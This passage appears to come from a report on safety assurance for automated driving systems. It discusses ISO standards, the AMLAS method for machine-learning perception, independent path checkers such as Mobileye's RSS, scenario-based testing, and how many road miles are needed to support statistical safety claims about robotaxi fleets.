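After these analyses, a developer still has to turn the results into a design and show that the design works. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO, April 2025), gives guidance on the whole process. The developer defines what the system does, sets criteria for acceptable risk and derives safety requirements from them, then designs, verifies and validates the system and monitors it in service. An annex covers AI, which is also the subject of ISO/PAS 8800.

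Verification tests whether the car meets its requirements, and validation tests whether a car that meets them is safe enough on real roads. Suppose the smoke analysis leads to a requirement that the car must slow to 15 km/h when it can see less than 20 metres. Verification would check that the car does this, while validation could show that 20 metres is the wrong threshold.

ISO/TS 5083 also covers things outside the driving system that it relies on, such as instructions for fire crews and the organisation of a robotaxi service. Under that heading, a developer could record and then test its assumption that remote agents will interpret a school bus correctly.

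The document has limited force for now. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full ISO standard. ISO exempts any system that was already in operation or under development when the document was published, including the established American services. By December 2025, eight months after publication, ISO had marked it for revision.

### What "we follow the standard" proves

In *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, Beuse and Lieu (2023) of Aurora name ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as notable standards that developers can consider. Aurora's own safety case framework includes a more general claim, that "prevailing industry best practices and standards are reviewed and adherence documented". Aurora deliberately names no standard in this claim so that it can drop an outdated one without rewriting the argument.

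That is a sensible way to run an engineering programme, but it gives an outsider little to check. The evidence Beuse and Lieu describe includes a library of standards with a record of how Aurora conforms to each. An outsider would need that record to know whether Aurora applies ISO 26262 in full, in part or with its own substitutes.

A plain statement that a company complies with ISO 26262 is evidence of an orderly process for dealing with faulty electronics. This matters because a car whose steering computer fails at 110 km/h is dangerous however well it recognises pedestrians. But the statement doesn't cover hazards that arise when the electronics are working properly, such as the system misreading smoke. It also doesn't identify the hazard-analysis method, because the standard leaves that choice to the company.

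The company also chooses its own assumptions. NHTSA's published ratings give ASIL B for an attentive driver. A carmaker could build to that level and comply with the standard even if its customers look at their phones while driving. One study that Becker and colleagues cite found that distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after an alert. In other studies, drivers took closer to 10 seconds to return their attention to the road, and a car at 110 km/h covers about 300 metres in that time. The first things to ask such a carmaker are therefore which controllability score it used and what evidence it has about its own customers.

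*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026), a paper by researchers from TU Braunschweig and industry, argues that collecting the documents that standards require was once enough to justify releasing a driver-assistance system, but that automated driving also needs a safety case. The standards are also changing quickly, and the paper calls them "far from flawless".

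### What the lists leave out

A hazard list can contain only what its writers imagined or found in their data. Becker and colleagues described driving situations with four variables: speed, type of road, whether the driver was manoeuvring, and whether pedestrians were present. These variables allow 96 combinations, which the researchers reduced to 48 workable scenarios. None includes smoke, a school bus or a closed lane. These omissions did little harm in a study of faulty electronics, but a robotaxi developer who used the same list would miss all three. Adding five kinds of weather and three of lighting would raise the 96 combinations to 1,440, but none would include a school bus.

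Developers try to catch omissions by using methods that are likely to miss different things, as Becker and colleagues did when they merged the results of HAZOP and STPA. Data from cars in service can reveal more omissions. Aurora's framework commits the company to finding and resolving anomalies that could affect safety. Requests for remote assistance also help by identifying scenes that the software had difficulty with. They don't reveal cases where the software assigns high confidence to a wrong output, because it doesn't request assistance in those cases.

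Nolte and colleagues want companies to revisit their original analysis using evidence from the road. If a company finds that it underestimated a risk, it should reassess and update the cars, and in severe cases take the whole fleet off the road until it has fixed the problem.

Some of that evidence comes from outsiders such as the Austin school district, which has reported several cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the school year began in 2025. The hazard was already known by the time of the January incident. Waymo had issued a recall in December 2025 over cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus and then passed it, and had said that every affected car had the new software by November. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after that fix. In November 2026 NHTSA began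 examining whether the fix was adequate and what was causing the violations.

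## Assuring the learned software

A hazard analysis can establish that a car must not miss a pedestrian near a crossing. The company then has to show that a trained network meets that requirement, even though nobody can interpret the network's parameters or list everything that counts as a pedestrian. Much of the research on this problem builds on AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance work into six stages and uses pedestrian detection as a recurring example.

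### AMLAS, stage by stage

The work starts with scoping, in which engineers state what the car needs from the learned component without mentioning machine learning. In one of the York examples, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. Engineers can set less demanding requirements for the network if a separate, hand-written component does part of the same job.

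In the second stage, they turn this into measurable quantities. A detector usually draws a box around each person in the image. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the box be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person, that its position be within 5 pixels of the true one, and that the detector identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The detector must also work in all the lighting conditions the car will encounter and for any pose.

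That translation can go wrong because the effect of a pixel error depends on its direction. With a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, an error of 5 pixels sideways misplaces a man 50 metres away by 15 centimetres. But if the software judges distance from where his feet meet the road, an error of 5 pixels upwards puts him more than 5 metres too far away. Both errors are within the limit, so the engineers would need a tighter vertical limit or another way to measure distance, such as lidar.

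The third stage deals with data. The images must come from cameras mounted as they will be on the car, cover the expected conditions, carry accurate labels and include enough of the less common cases. Full coverage is rarely possible. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations for a network that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. Engineers have to find the gaps in the data and justify each one.

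They also divide the data into three sets. Developers train on one and check their own work on another. The third, the verification set, consists of realistic cases chosen to make the model fail. Developers must not see this set, because they could then produce a model that passes on those images but fails on similar ones.

In the fourth stage, training, developers usually build several candidate models, each of which may be best at something different, such as spotting cyclists or children. They record why they chose the one they did.

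In the fifth stage, verification, engineers run the chosen model on the hidden data. They can also try to prove mathematically that small changes to an image will not change the result. Such proofs are sound but narrow. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers may know a network gives the same answer when pixel values change by less than 0.06, yet still know little about how it copes with rain.

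In the last stage, deployment, engineers test the network inside the car, predict the errors it will still make and design the rest of the car to tolerate them. The car must also check whether the assumptions behind the training still hold. In the York example, a car whose detector is meant only for daylight measures the light level and hands control to a human when it gets dark. A driverless car would have to slow down or stop instead.

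*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the method produces 34 pieces of evidence. This makes it hard for a company to skip a step unnoticed. But the method starts from the assumption that the vehicle's safety requirements are correct, so a company could complete all six stages for a detector with an accuracy of 0.93 and still not know whether 0.93 is good enough.

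### Ten misses in a row

One way to tolerate errors is to combine several camera frames. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector that needs 80% accuracy but can't achieve it on every frame, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. If a detector is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent from frame to frame, the majority of five frames will be right 94% of the time. But if the detector misses a man because of his dark coat, he is wearing it in all five frames, and taking the majority doesn't help.

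The same assumption of independence can make a detector look almost perfect. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is too rare for any fleet to encounter. At 20 frames a second, ten frames last half a second. In the kerb example, a delay of that length left the car 5.6 metres less in which to brake.

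Now suppose that after each miss there is a 90% chance of missing the next frame too, because the light and the coat have hardly changed. The probability that any given ten consecutive frames are all misses is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 1 in 260.

| How the misses occur | Share of frames missed | Chance that ten given frames are all misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 90% of misses continue into the next frame | 1% | 0.4% |
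| One pedestrian in 100 is missed in every frame | 1% | 1% |

All three detectors get the same score per frame. A detector that missed 5% of frames, with each miss independent of the others, would be much safer than either of the last two, because the car can keep tracking a pedestrian through a brief gap in detection but can't track one it never detected.

A company should therefore measure how long the detector takes to report each pedestrian who comes close enough to matter. Engineers can then examine the longest delays by lighting, clothing and distance. Outsiders who are told that a detector is "99% accurate" should ask how long its misses last, because the percentage doesn't show this.

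### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

AMLAS is university guidance for any autonomous system. In December 2024, ISO published a document specifically for the car industry, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI but leaves the hazard analysis to those two standards.

It covers much of the same ground as AMLAS, some of it in more detail. Datasets have their own life cycle, which includes safety analysis, verification and maintenance. For example, if people labelling images tend to miss pedestrians half hidden behind vans, the safety analysis should find this before the network learns to miss them too. One clause covers trust in the software tools that developers use for training, and another covers collecting data from cars in service. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026)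 explains that under this standard, developers derive their AI safety requirements partly from weaknesses they find in operation. The guidance also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so a company needs evidence for a learned backup system as well as for the main one.

The document sets no pass mark. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and is changing too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document focuses on principles for building an argument specific to each project. It also does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. By February 2026 it was already due for revision.

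*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the more serious criticism that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, which nobody has done for Level 3 systems. The table of misses shows why this is difficult. Engineers can't turn a limit on injuries into a limit on missed frames until they know how the misses cluster, and they can learn that only by testing the detector. A company that says it follows ISO/PAS 8800 should be able to state its error limit and show how it derived it.

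### When there is no box to measure

An end-to-end model doesn't have to draw a box around the pedestrian, and if it doesn't, the 5-pixel limit can't be applied. Marco Pavone, who leads autonomous vehicle research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that such systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", as Maginative's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos* reports. In other words, engineers can't test the parts separately and conclude from the results that the whole system works.

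When learned software has complete control of a vehicle, its safety requirements have to describe what the vehicle does. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to software that learns by trial and error. In its example, a learned controller drives a simulated delivery vehicle and has the same requirements as the vehicle, such as reaching the destination in at least 60% of missions and spending no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The paper also replaces AMLAS's three datasets with plans for training and testing, because the situations such a vehicle encounters depend on its previous actions.

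The requirement is now that the car stops short of the man at the kerb. Engineers can test this in simulation or on a track, but a pass is harder to interpret than a correct bounding box, because the car might have slowed for a red light behind him. To check, they can remove the man and rerun the test. If the car's path stays the same, it was not responding to him the first time.

Developers can also make a large model produce intermediate results. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that Waymo trains end to end but that also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these outputs to check the model's results while the car is driving. But the model's components also exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, so a model could list a pedestrian correctly and still fail to account for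 him when planning a path.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems" cannot meet the company's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies using this approach. Waymo has more driverless experience than any of them, which is a reason to take the statement seriously. But as Axios notes, Waymo also has a commercial interest in a standard that its rivals would struggle to meet. The interview includes no test results that would let an outsider compare end-to-end systems with Waymo's design.

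### SimLingo and the passenger's instructions

A vision-language-action model drives using camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and it also produces explanations. The instructions create a new hazard, because a passenger could tell the car to reverse when a child is standing behind it.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built a partial safety case for one such model, the research system SimLingo. Its top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its only sensor. Two of the supporting claims are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. The second matters because a car that rejected every instruction would not reach its destination.

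Yu and colleagues listed nine situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing, and asked what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each. Conventional hazard analysis stops there, but they also recorded what should happen after a safe instruction, because the same words, such as "Turn left now", can be safe on an empty road and deadly elsewhere.

The argument is clear but has little evidence behind it, and that evidence applies only to the simulator. Yu and colleagues do not report how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions or wrongly refuses safe ones. They leave ambiguous and deliberately hostile instructions to future work, along with conflicts between what the camera shows and what the passenger says.

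Some of the missing evidence would not be hard to collect. If a tester drew 300 dangerous instructions at random from those passengers might realistically give, and SimLingo rejected all of them, the tester could be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1 in 100 such instructions. The hard part is drawing a random sample, because nobody has a list of what passengers will say.

A driving model's explanations are weaker evidence of why it acted than they appear to be. If a model outputs "slowing for a pedestrian" while it slows, the explanation matches the action, but the pedestrian may not have caused the model to slow. To check, engineers would still have to remove the pedestrian from the scene and run it again.

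### Checking the path before the car follows it

Companies that can't fully verify a large model often put a simpler, independent checker after it. The model proposes a path, and the checker can reject the path or brake. If the checker is simple enough to verify, the company can rely less on the model.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, published the best-known set of rules for such a checker. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One rule sets the minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

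d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ (2·b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f is the speed of the car in front. The rule is based on the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at rate a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

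Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8. The minimum distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the gap is smaller, the rear car must brake.

An engineer can verify this rule completely, even if the planner whose paths it checks is very complicated. But the company chooses the rule's assumptions. If it assumed its car would always brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap would shrink to 22 metres, but the car might not brake that hard on a wet road. The rule also takes its distances and speeds from the perception system, so it can't check the gap to a car that the system misses.

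Zoox's checker addresses that weakness by doing its own perception. According to CleanTechnica's reprint of the company's framework, the checker uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether a planned path is safe or whether to intervene. Zoox's job advert *Software Engineer* (2026) adds that this perception combines geometric algorithms with deep learning, processes raw sensor data and looks for imminent collisions along the intended path.

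The geometric part could help with the man at the kerb. A checker only has to detect something solid in the way to stop for him, even if it can't classify him as a pedestrian. On a dry road, a car doing 40 km/h can stop in about 10 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, including the distance it travels in the fifth of a second before the brakes take effect. He stepped out 20 metres ahead, so the checker would still have time to stop the car if the main system misclassified him as a signpost for nearly a second.

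Nvidia sells safeguards for AI driving systems to other companies. Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. Self Driving Cars 360 describes Nvidia's safeguards as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking. Waymo has a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths its model generates.

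*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for building the safety argument for an end-to-end driving system. The paper, by researchers from the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end software, reports that developers of such systems cannot rely on standards alone because validated ones do not yet exist. Developers using the method write down "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, and either answer each one or accept it as a remaining risk. This is a useful discipline for making the argument, but it doesn't add a safeguard to the car.

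### When the checker misses the same man

A safety argument that relies on a checker is weaker if the checker fails in the same situations as the system it checks. Suppose the main system misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the checker misses 1 in 100. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian 1 time in a million. But the pedestrians the main system misses are mostly hard to detect. If the checker also misses half of the pedestrians that the main system misses, both fail for 1 in 20,000, and the checker halves the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold.

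The relevant figure is therefore the checker's miss rate on cases the main system got wrong. A company can measure it by running the checker on such cases from simulation, track tests and logs. No published description of these safeguards includes this figure.

An outsider can at least ask what the two systems have in common. They may use the same sensors, in which case mud or glare can cause both to fail. If engineers trained both on the same images, those images may include no pedestrians in wheelchairs. The designers may also have made the same assumption in both systems, for example that a grey cloud above the road is harmless steam. Separate computers and separate code don't remove any of these shared weaknesses.

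Zoox's checker runs its own software but appears to share the vehicle's sensors, which could matter in cases like the one behind Zoox's smoke recall. After the robotaxi entered the fire scene in June 2026, it braked hard while trying to steer away, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The report doesn't mention the checker. The checker may have caused the hard braking, in which case it worked, but late. Or it may have contributed nothing, because it looks for solid obstacles, not smoke.

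Waymo's safeguards may also overlap because they rely on the same foundation model. The model that generates the car's paths also produces signals for validating them, and versions of it power the simulator that tests the driving software and the "Critic" that grades it. If the model represents people in wheelchairs poorly, the car might miss one and the Critic might still rate the drive highly. The overlap may be smaller than this suggests, because Waymo adapts the model separately to each job, and software that reviews a recorded drive can use later frames, in which the person may be easy to see. To find out, Waymo would need to test the Critic on errors that people or other instruments had found independently.

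Making a checker more cautious also makes it more likely to brake unnecessarily, which can cause rear-end crashes. In April 2024 a motorcycle hit the back of a Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco after the software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard, according to a recall document published by NHTSA. It's unclear from the document whether the checker was responsible, but any checker that can brake can make this mistake. Suppose a car needs its checker to intervene once in 100,000 miles and the checker brakes unnecessarily once in 10,000. Ten of every eleven interventions would then be false alarms. Companies should publish how often their checkers miss real dangers and how often they brake unnecessarily, since reducing one rate can increase the other.

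### Noticing the unfamiliar

A checker evaluates whether a path is safe. Another kind of monitor detects scenes unlike anything in the training data, so that the car can slow down before the driving model makes a mistake. A common method compares the numbers that an image produces in one of the network's inner layers with those from the training images. If the distance between them exceeds a set limit, the software treats the scene as unfamiliar.

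The threshold is hard to set. At 20 frames a second, a monitor that flags 1% of ordinary frames would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. To average one false alarm in ten hours of driving, it could flag only 1 in 720,000 ordinary frames, and a threshold that strict would miss many scenes that really are strange.

Unfamiliarity is not a reliable measure of danger. A car may brake correctly for a man in a carnival costume even if nothing in the training data resembles him, while dangerous smoke may look familiar because it resembles manhole steam. The network's confidence score is also unreliable, because it can be high when the network is wrong.

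Waymo is trying to reduce the number of scenes that are unfamiliar to its software. Part of its model builds on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, which was trained on far more than driving data. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with a clear lane beside it. A system that only checked for free space might carry on, but Waymo's model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo gives no figures for how often this works.

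A driving system can also fail on a hazard its developers anticipated. According to the report for Zoox's smoke recall, the software update "enhances existing capability" to detect heavy smoke. Zoox had therefore already built some smoke detection, but it was too weak for the scene in June. Zoox reviewed similar events and found no others of the kind, so it has very little real data for testing the improvement.

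### Retesting after retraining

Fixing a learned system usually means retraining it, which can change its behaviour in any situation. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require a company to repeat the deployment stage for every update. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise covers retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment together.

An overall score is a poor guide to whether an update is safe. If the old version fails in 100 of 10,000 recorded scenes and the new one fails in 80, the new version might have fixed 60 failures and introduced 40. Engineers have to compare the two versions scene by scene and examine the 40 new failures most closely, since a single failure to stop for a child could outweigh all the improvements.

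Zoox replays recorded drives through its latest software, prioritizing rare and dangerous events. Human drivers then supervise the new version in test vehicles before the company approves it for driverless use, according to CleanTechnica. This process should catch faults that the new version introduces in situations Zoox has recorded, but is less likely to catch them in situations that neither the recordings nor the test drives include.

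When the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains on them, and tests the result with the simulator and the Critic. This is an efficient way to learn from a large fleet, but once developers have trained on a scene, a pass on it no longer shows that they have fixed the general problem. After a recall over school buses, for example, the verification team needs to test with buses, streets and lighting that the developers have never used.

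Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company's recall. The new software may have covered too narrow a range of cases, but there may also be other causes, such as the remote agents.

Companies that build on someone else's model have less control over when it changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that a supplier may update a model without notice, so that the safety case describes a version no longer in use. A carmaker can prevent this by keeping a fixed copy in its cars and retesting before it accepts a newer version.

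## Testing in simulation, on test tracks and on the road

A company that retrains its driving software has to test the new version before using it to carry passengers. It can drive on public roads and count the crashes. This works for minor collisions, which are fairly common, but measuring deaths this way takes an enormous number of miles.

### How far 3 million miles goes

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at an average rate of r per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. A company with a clean record over n miles can rule out any rate that would have made such a record unlikely, and the usual threshold for "unlikely" is 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the event-free miles that support a claim of "no more than r" with 95% confidence:

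n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock did this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The same formula gives much smaller numbers for less serious events:

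| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Any crash, with an estimate for unreported ones | 382 | 0.8 million |

Zoox had driven about 3 million miles when it published its safety method in August 2026. If no event of a given type had occurred in that distance, the company could claim a rate below 1 per million miles, or 100 per 100 million. That is below the human rate for reported crashes but about 92 times the human rate for deaths. A fleet with ten times the human death rate would have a 72% chance of covering 3 million miles without a death.

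Real fleets have crashes, and each one raises the number of miles needed to show that a fleet crashes less often than human drivers. Human drivers would have 5.7 reported crashes on average in 3 million miles. A fleet with one crash over that distance could show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, but a fleet with two could not. For deaths, a single fatal crash raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

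Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to drive even farther, 8.8 billion miles, to estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%. That is enough driving for about 96 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based their estimates of the miles needed on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because that comes from the exact probability of having no deaths.

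The formula also assumes that r stays the same throughout. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026 and has probably passed 275 million since, but with many versions of its software. The miles must also resemble the driving the company wants to make a claim about. Topan, Anand and colleagues warn in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* that a dataset with too many motorway miles can't support claims about city junctions.

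### Adding up scenarios

Engineers can learn more per test by focusing on the situations in which crashes happen. In scenario-based testing, they write down a short sequence of events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. They find these sequences in hazard analyses, police crash records, dashcam footage, studies of ordinary drivers in instrumented cars, and the company's own logs. They then run the software through each sequence many times, varying details such as the car's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian appears and the light. Ten values for each of six details would make a million versions of one scenario, so engineers have to choose a sample.

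To turn the results into a crash rate, they multiply how often the car meets each scenario (its exposure) by the probability of a collision when it does, and add up the products. Here is an invented example with three scenarios:

| Scenario | Times met per million miles | Chance of a collision each time | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 200 | 0.1% | 0.20 |
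| Car runs a red light across the path | 5 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 10 | 1% | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.50 |

If the engineers took the pedestrian figure from a suburb, but the car will work in a city centre where people step out eight times as often, the last row should be 80 × 1%, or 0.80, and the total should be 1.20. A company with a limit of one collision per million miles would have passed software that should have failed, even though the simulation results are the same with either figure. An error of this size is realistic. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that Waymo's test cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and central Phoenix as in suburban Chandler, Arizona.

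Smith explains in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* that the truck developer Kodiak adds severity as a third factor. If a collision seriously injures someone 1% of the time in the first scenario, 10% in the second and 30% in the third, the mistake about pedestrians multiplies serious injuries by five but collisions by only 2.4.

Exposure figures come from driving, so a shortage of road miles makes them uncertain too. A company that met 15 red-light runners in 3 million miles would estimate 5 per million, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3 to 8. A scenario that nobody has listed, such as thick smoke across the road, is left out of the total, however dangerous it is.

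### Searching for rare failures

Engineers learn little from varying a scenario at random, because the car handles nearly every version without trouble. Zoox therefore uses optimisation software to search for the conditions in which a simulated collision is most likely, then generates finer variations of those conditions, according to CleanTechnica.

A search like this produces many collisions, so the company can't read a crash rate directly from the results. Suppose it finds that the car hits the pedestrian in 30% of tests when he appears less than 8 metres ahead at dusk. If only 1 in 1,000 pedestrians who step out do so in those conditions, these cases add 0.03 percentage points to the chance of a collision each time someone steps out. Zoox corrects for this by weighting its results with data on what its fleet encounters. The weights are least certain for the rarest conditions, which the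 fleet has seldom or never encountered.

Kodiak also searches for failures inside the software. Its BreakPoint tool adds realistic errors to the signals that pass between parts of the driving system, such as a slightly wrong speed measurement, and keeps adjusting the errors to try to cause a collision. Smith reports that it found that the perception system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles at industrial sites. BreakPoint took minutes to find this scenario, which Kodiak estimates would have come up only once in tens of thousands of miles of driving.

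Kodiak's example shows that the search is usefully quick, but not whether it can find failures too rare for road testing to reveal. A failure that happens once in 50,000 miles isn't very rare. It would happen 2,000 times in 100 million miles, roughly the distance over which human drivers cause one death. A better feature of Kodiak's method is that it raises the estimated risk when evidence is missing, which gives engineers a reason to test scenarios they have neglected.

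### The driver who never looks away

Waymo has documented its scenario tests more fully than any other company has. Its collision avoidance testing covers conflicts that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light, and compares the car's response with that of an attentive human. Waymo uses other methods for sensor failures and for conflicts its own car causes.

The human in the comparison is a computer model that Waymo calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". A driver's response time is hard to define on a real road because it is often unclear when to start timing. Waymo starts when another road user does something surprising. The model's response time is a constant plus a multiple of the time the surprise takes to unfold, so it responds quickly to a sudden change, such as the car ahead braking hard, and more slowly to a danger that develops gradually.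 Waymo's researchers fitted the constant and the multiplier to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road.

The simulation then runs the model driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever response has the best outcome. Real drivers have to choose without knowing the outcome, so this makes the benchmark harder for the car to beat. Waymo can make it harder still by reducing the constant in the response time. Waymo sets a stricter value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, but Kusano and colleagues don't give either value, so outsiders can't work out how quickly the benchmark driver reacts.

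Waymo tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. When the model replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The model clearly performed much better than the people in those crashes. The difference between the model and the software is less certain because it amounts to one crash in eight in a small set from one suburb.

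### 13,000 conflicts in San Francisco and Phoenix

Before Waymo removed the human drivers from its cars in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its engineers took the test scenarios they had used in Chandler, dropped irrelevant ones such as roundabouts, and looked for what was missing. Their test cars met crowds of more than 20 pedestrians 50 times as often in San Francisco as in Chandler. In the two new areas, people on scooters and skateboards passed close by at speed 17 times as often as in Chandler. The engineers added scenarios for a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd, another who jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck, and a scooter rider who suddenly leaves a crossing.

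The engineers staged most scenarios on a test track, with people or mannequins, and recorded what the car's sensors measured. New software can then drive through the recording in simulation. The engineers can also change the speed or position of the other road users in the recording to make a collision harder to avoid, without endangering anyone. When a scenario was too dangerous to stage, or needed something the track didn't have, such as a tram, they generated the sensor data instead of recording it.

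Scenarios in which every driver would avoid a crash, or none would, are of little use for comparing drivers. Waymo therefore runs its model of a human driver with several response times and checks whether the slower versions crash significantly more often. If they don't in some group of scenarios, the engineers add more scenarios to that group.

This evaluation had 35 groups, each covering one type of conflict with one type of road user, and two broad categories, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. To pass, the car had to do at least as well as the model in every group and both categories, both at avoiding collisions and at avoiding collisions likely to injure someone seriously. "Likely" means at least a 5% chance of serious injury for a crash between vehicles, 10% for an adult pedestrian and 1.5% for a child.

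The evaluation covered more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo's software passed, and the company then repeated the whole evaluation in simulated light fog. Kusano and colleagues don't say how many collisions the car or the model had in each group, so the margin by which the software passed is unknown.

A pass can't be converted into crashes per mile, because Waymo doesn't weight these scenarios by how often they occur on the road. Scoring by group also means the car can pass a group even if it crashes in scenarios that the model handled safely. An overall score can hide individual failures in the same way when engineers compare two software versions.

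Interpreting the results also takes some judgement. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, Waymo's new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version because it braked early and hard, where the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the person. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the group still met the criterion.

Waymo also checked whether its scenarios covered the conflicts that arose on the road. Its engineers reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and the simulation predicted a crash if the driver had not. The existing scenarios covered most of these cases, as Kusano and colleagues emphasise, but even after a careful search they didn't cover 106, about a quarter. Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. A company that relied on its scenario library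 alone would have missed all 106.

### When nobody else reacts

Replaying recorded drives through new software, as Zoox does, costs little and tests the software on situations that really happened. But the other road users' movements are fixed in the recording, so they can't respond when the new software drives differently.

Suppose a company tests new software by replaying a recording in which a van was following the test car. The old software drove straight on, but the new version brakes for a pedestrian. The recorded van keeps its old speed and hits the back of the car, although a real van driver would probably have braked. Replay can also make software look better than it is. If a recorded driver gave way because the test car was moving steadily, that driver still gives way when the new version hesitates, so the replay doesn't show the confusion this would cause on a real street.

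Some tests don't require simulated vehicles to react to the car being tested. Topan and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason. The unnecessary braking is the failure, so engineers can count it without knowing what the car behind would have done. But to test turns across traffic, they need a simulation in which the other vehicles react.

*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise that the self-driving company Nuro uses. The software drives through the recording until a conflict begins. A model of human behaviour then controls the other road user, with a range of possible response times. If a crash follows for some response times but not others, the conflict counts as a fraction of a collision. In one replay, Nuro's car stopped for no reason while turning right into traffic. The model predicted that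 91.5% of drivers would avoid the car and 8.5% would hit it hard enough to injure someone, so the conflict counted as 0.085 injury collisions.

In a test on 17 real crashes and 65 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving, the model estimated 17.15 collisions, 1% too many. A version in which nobody reacted estimated 34.

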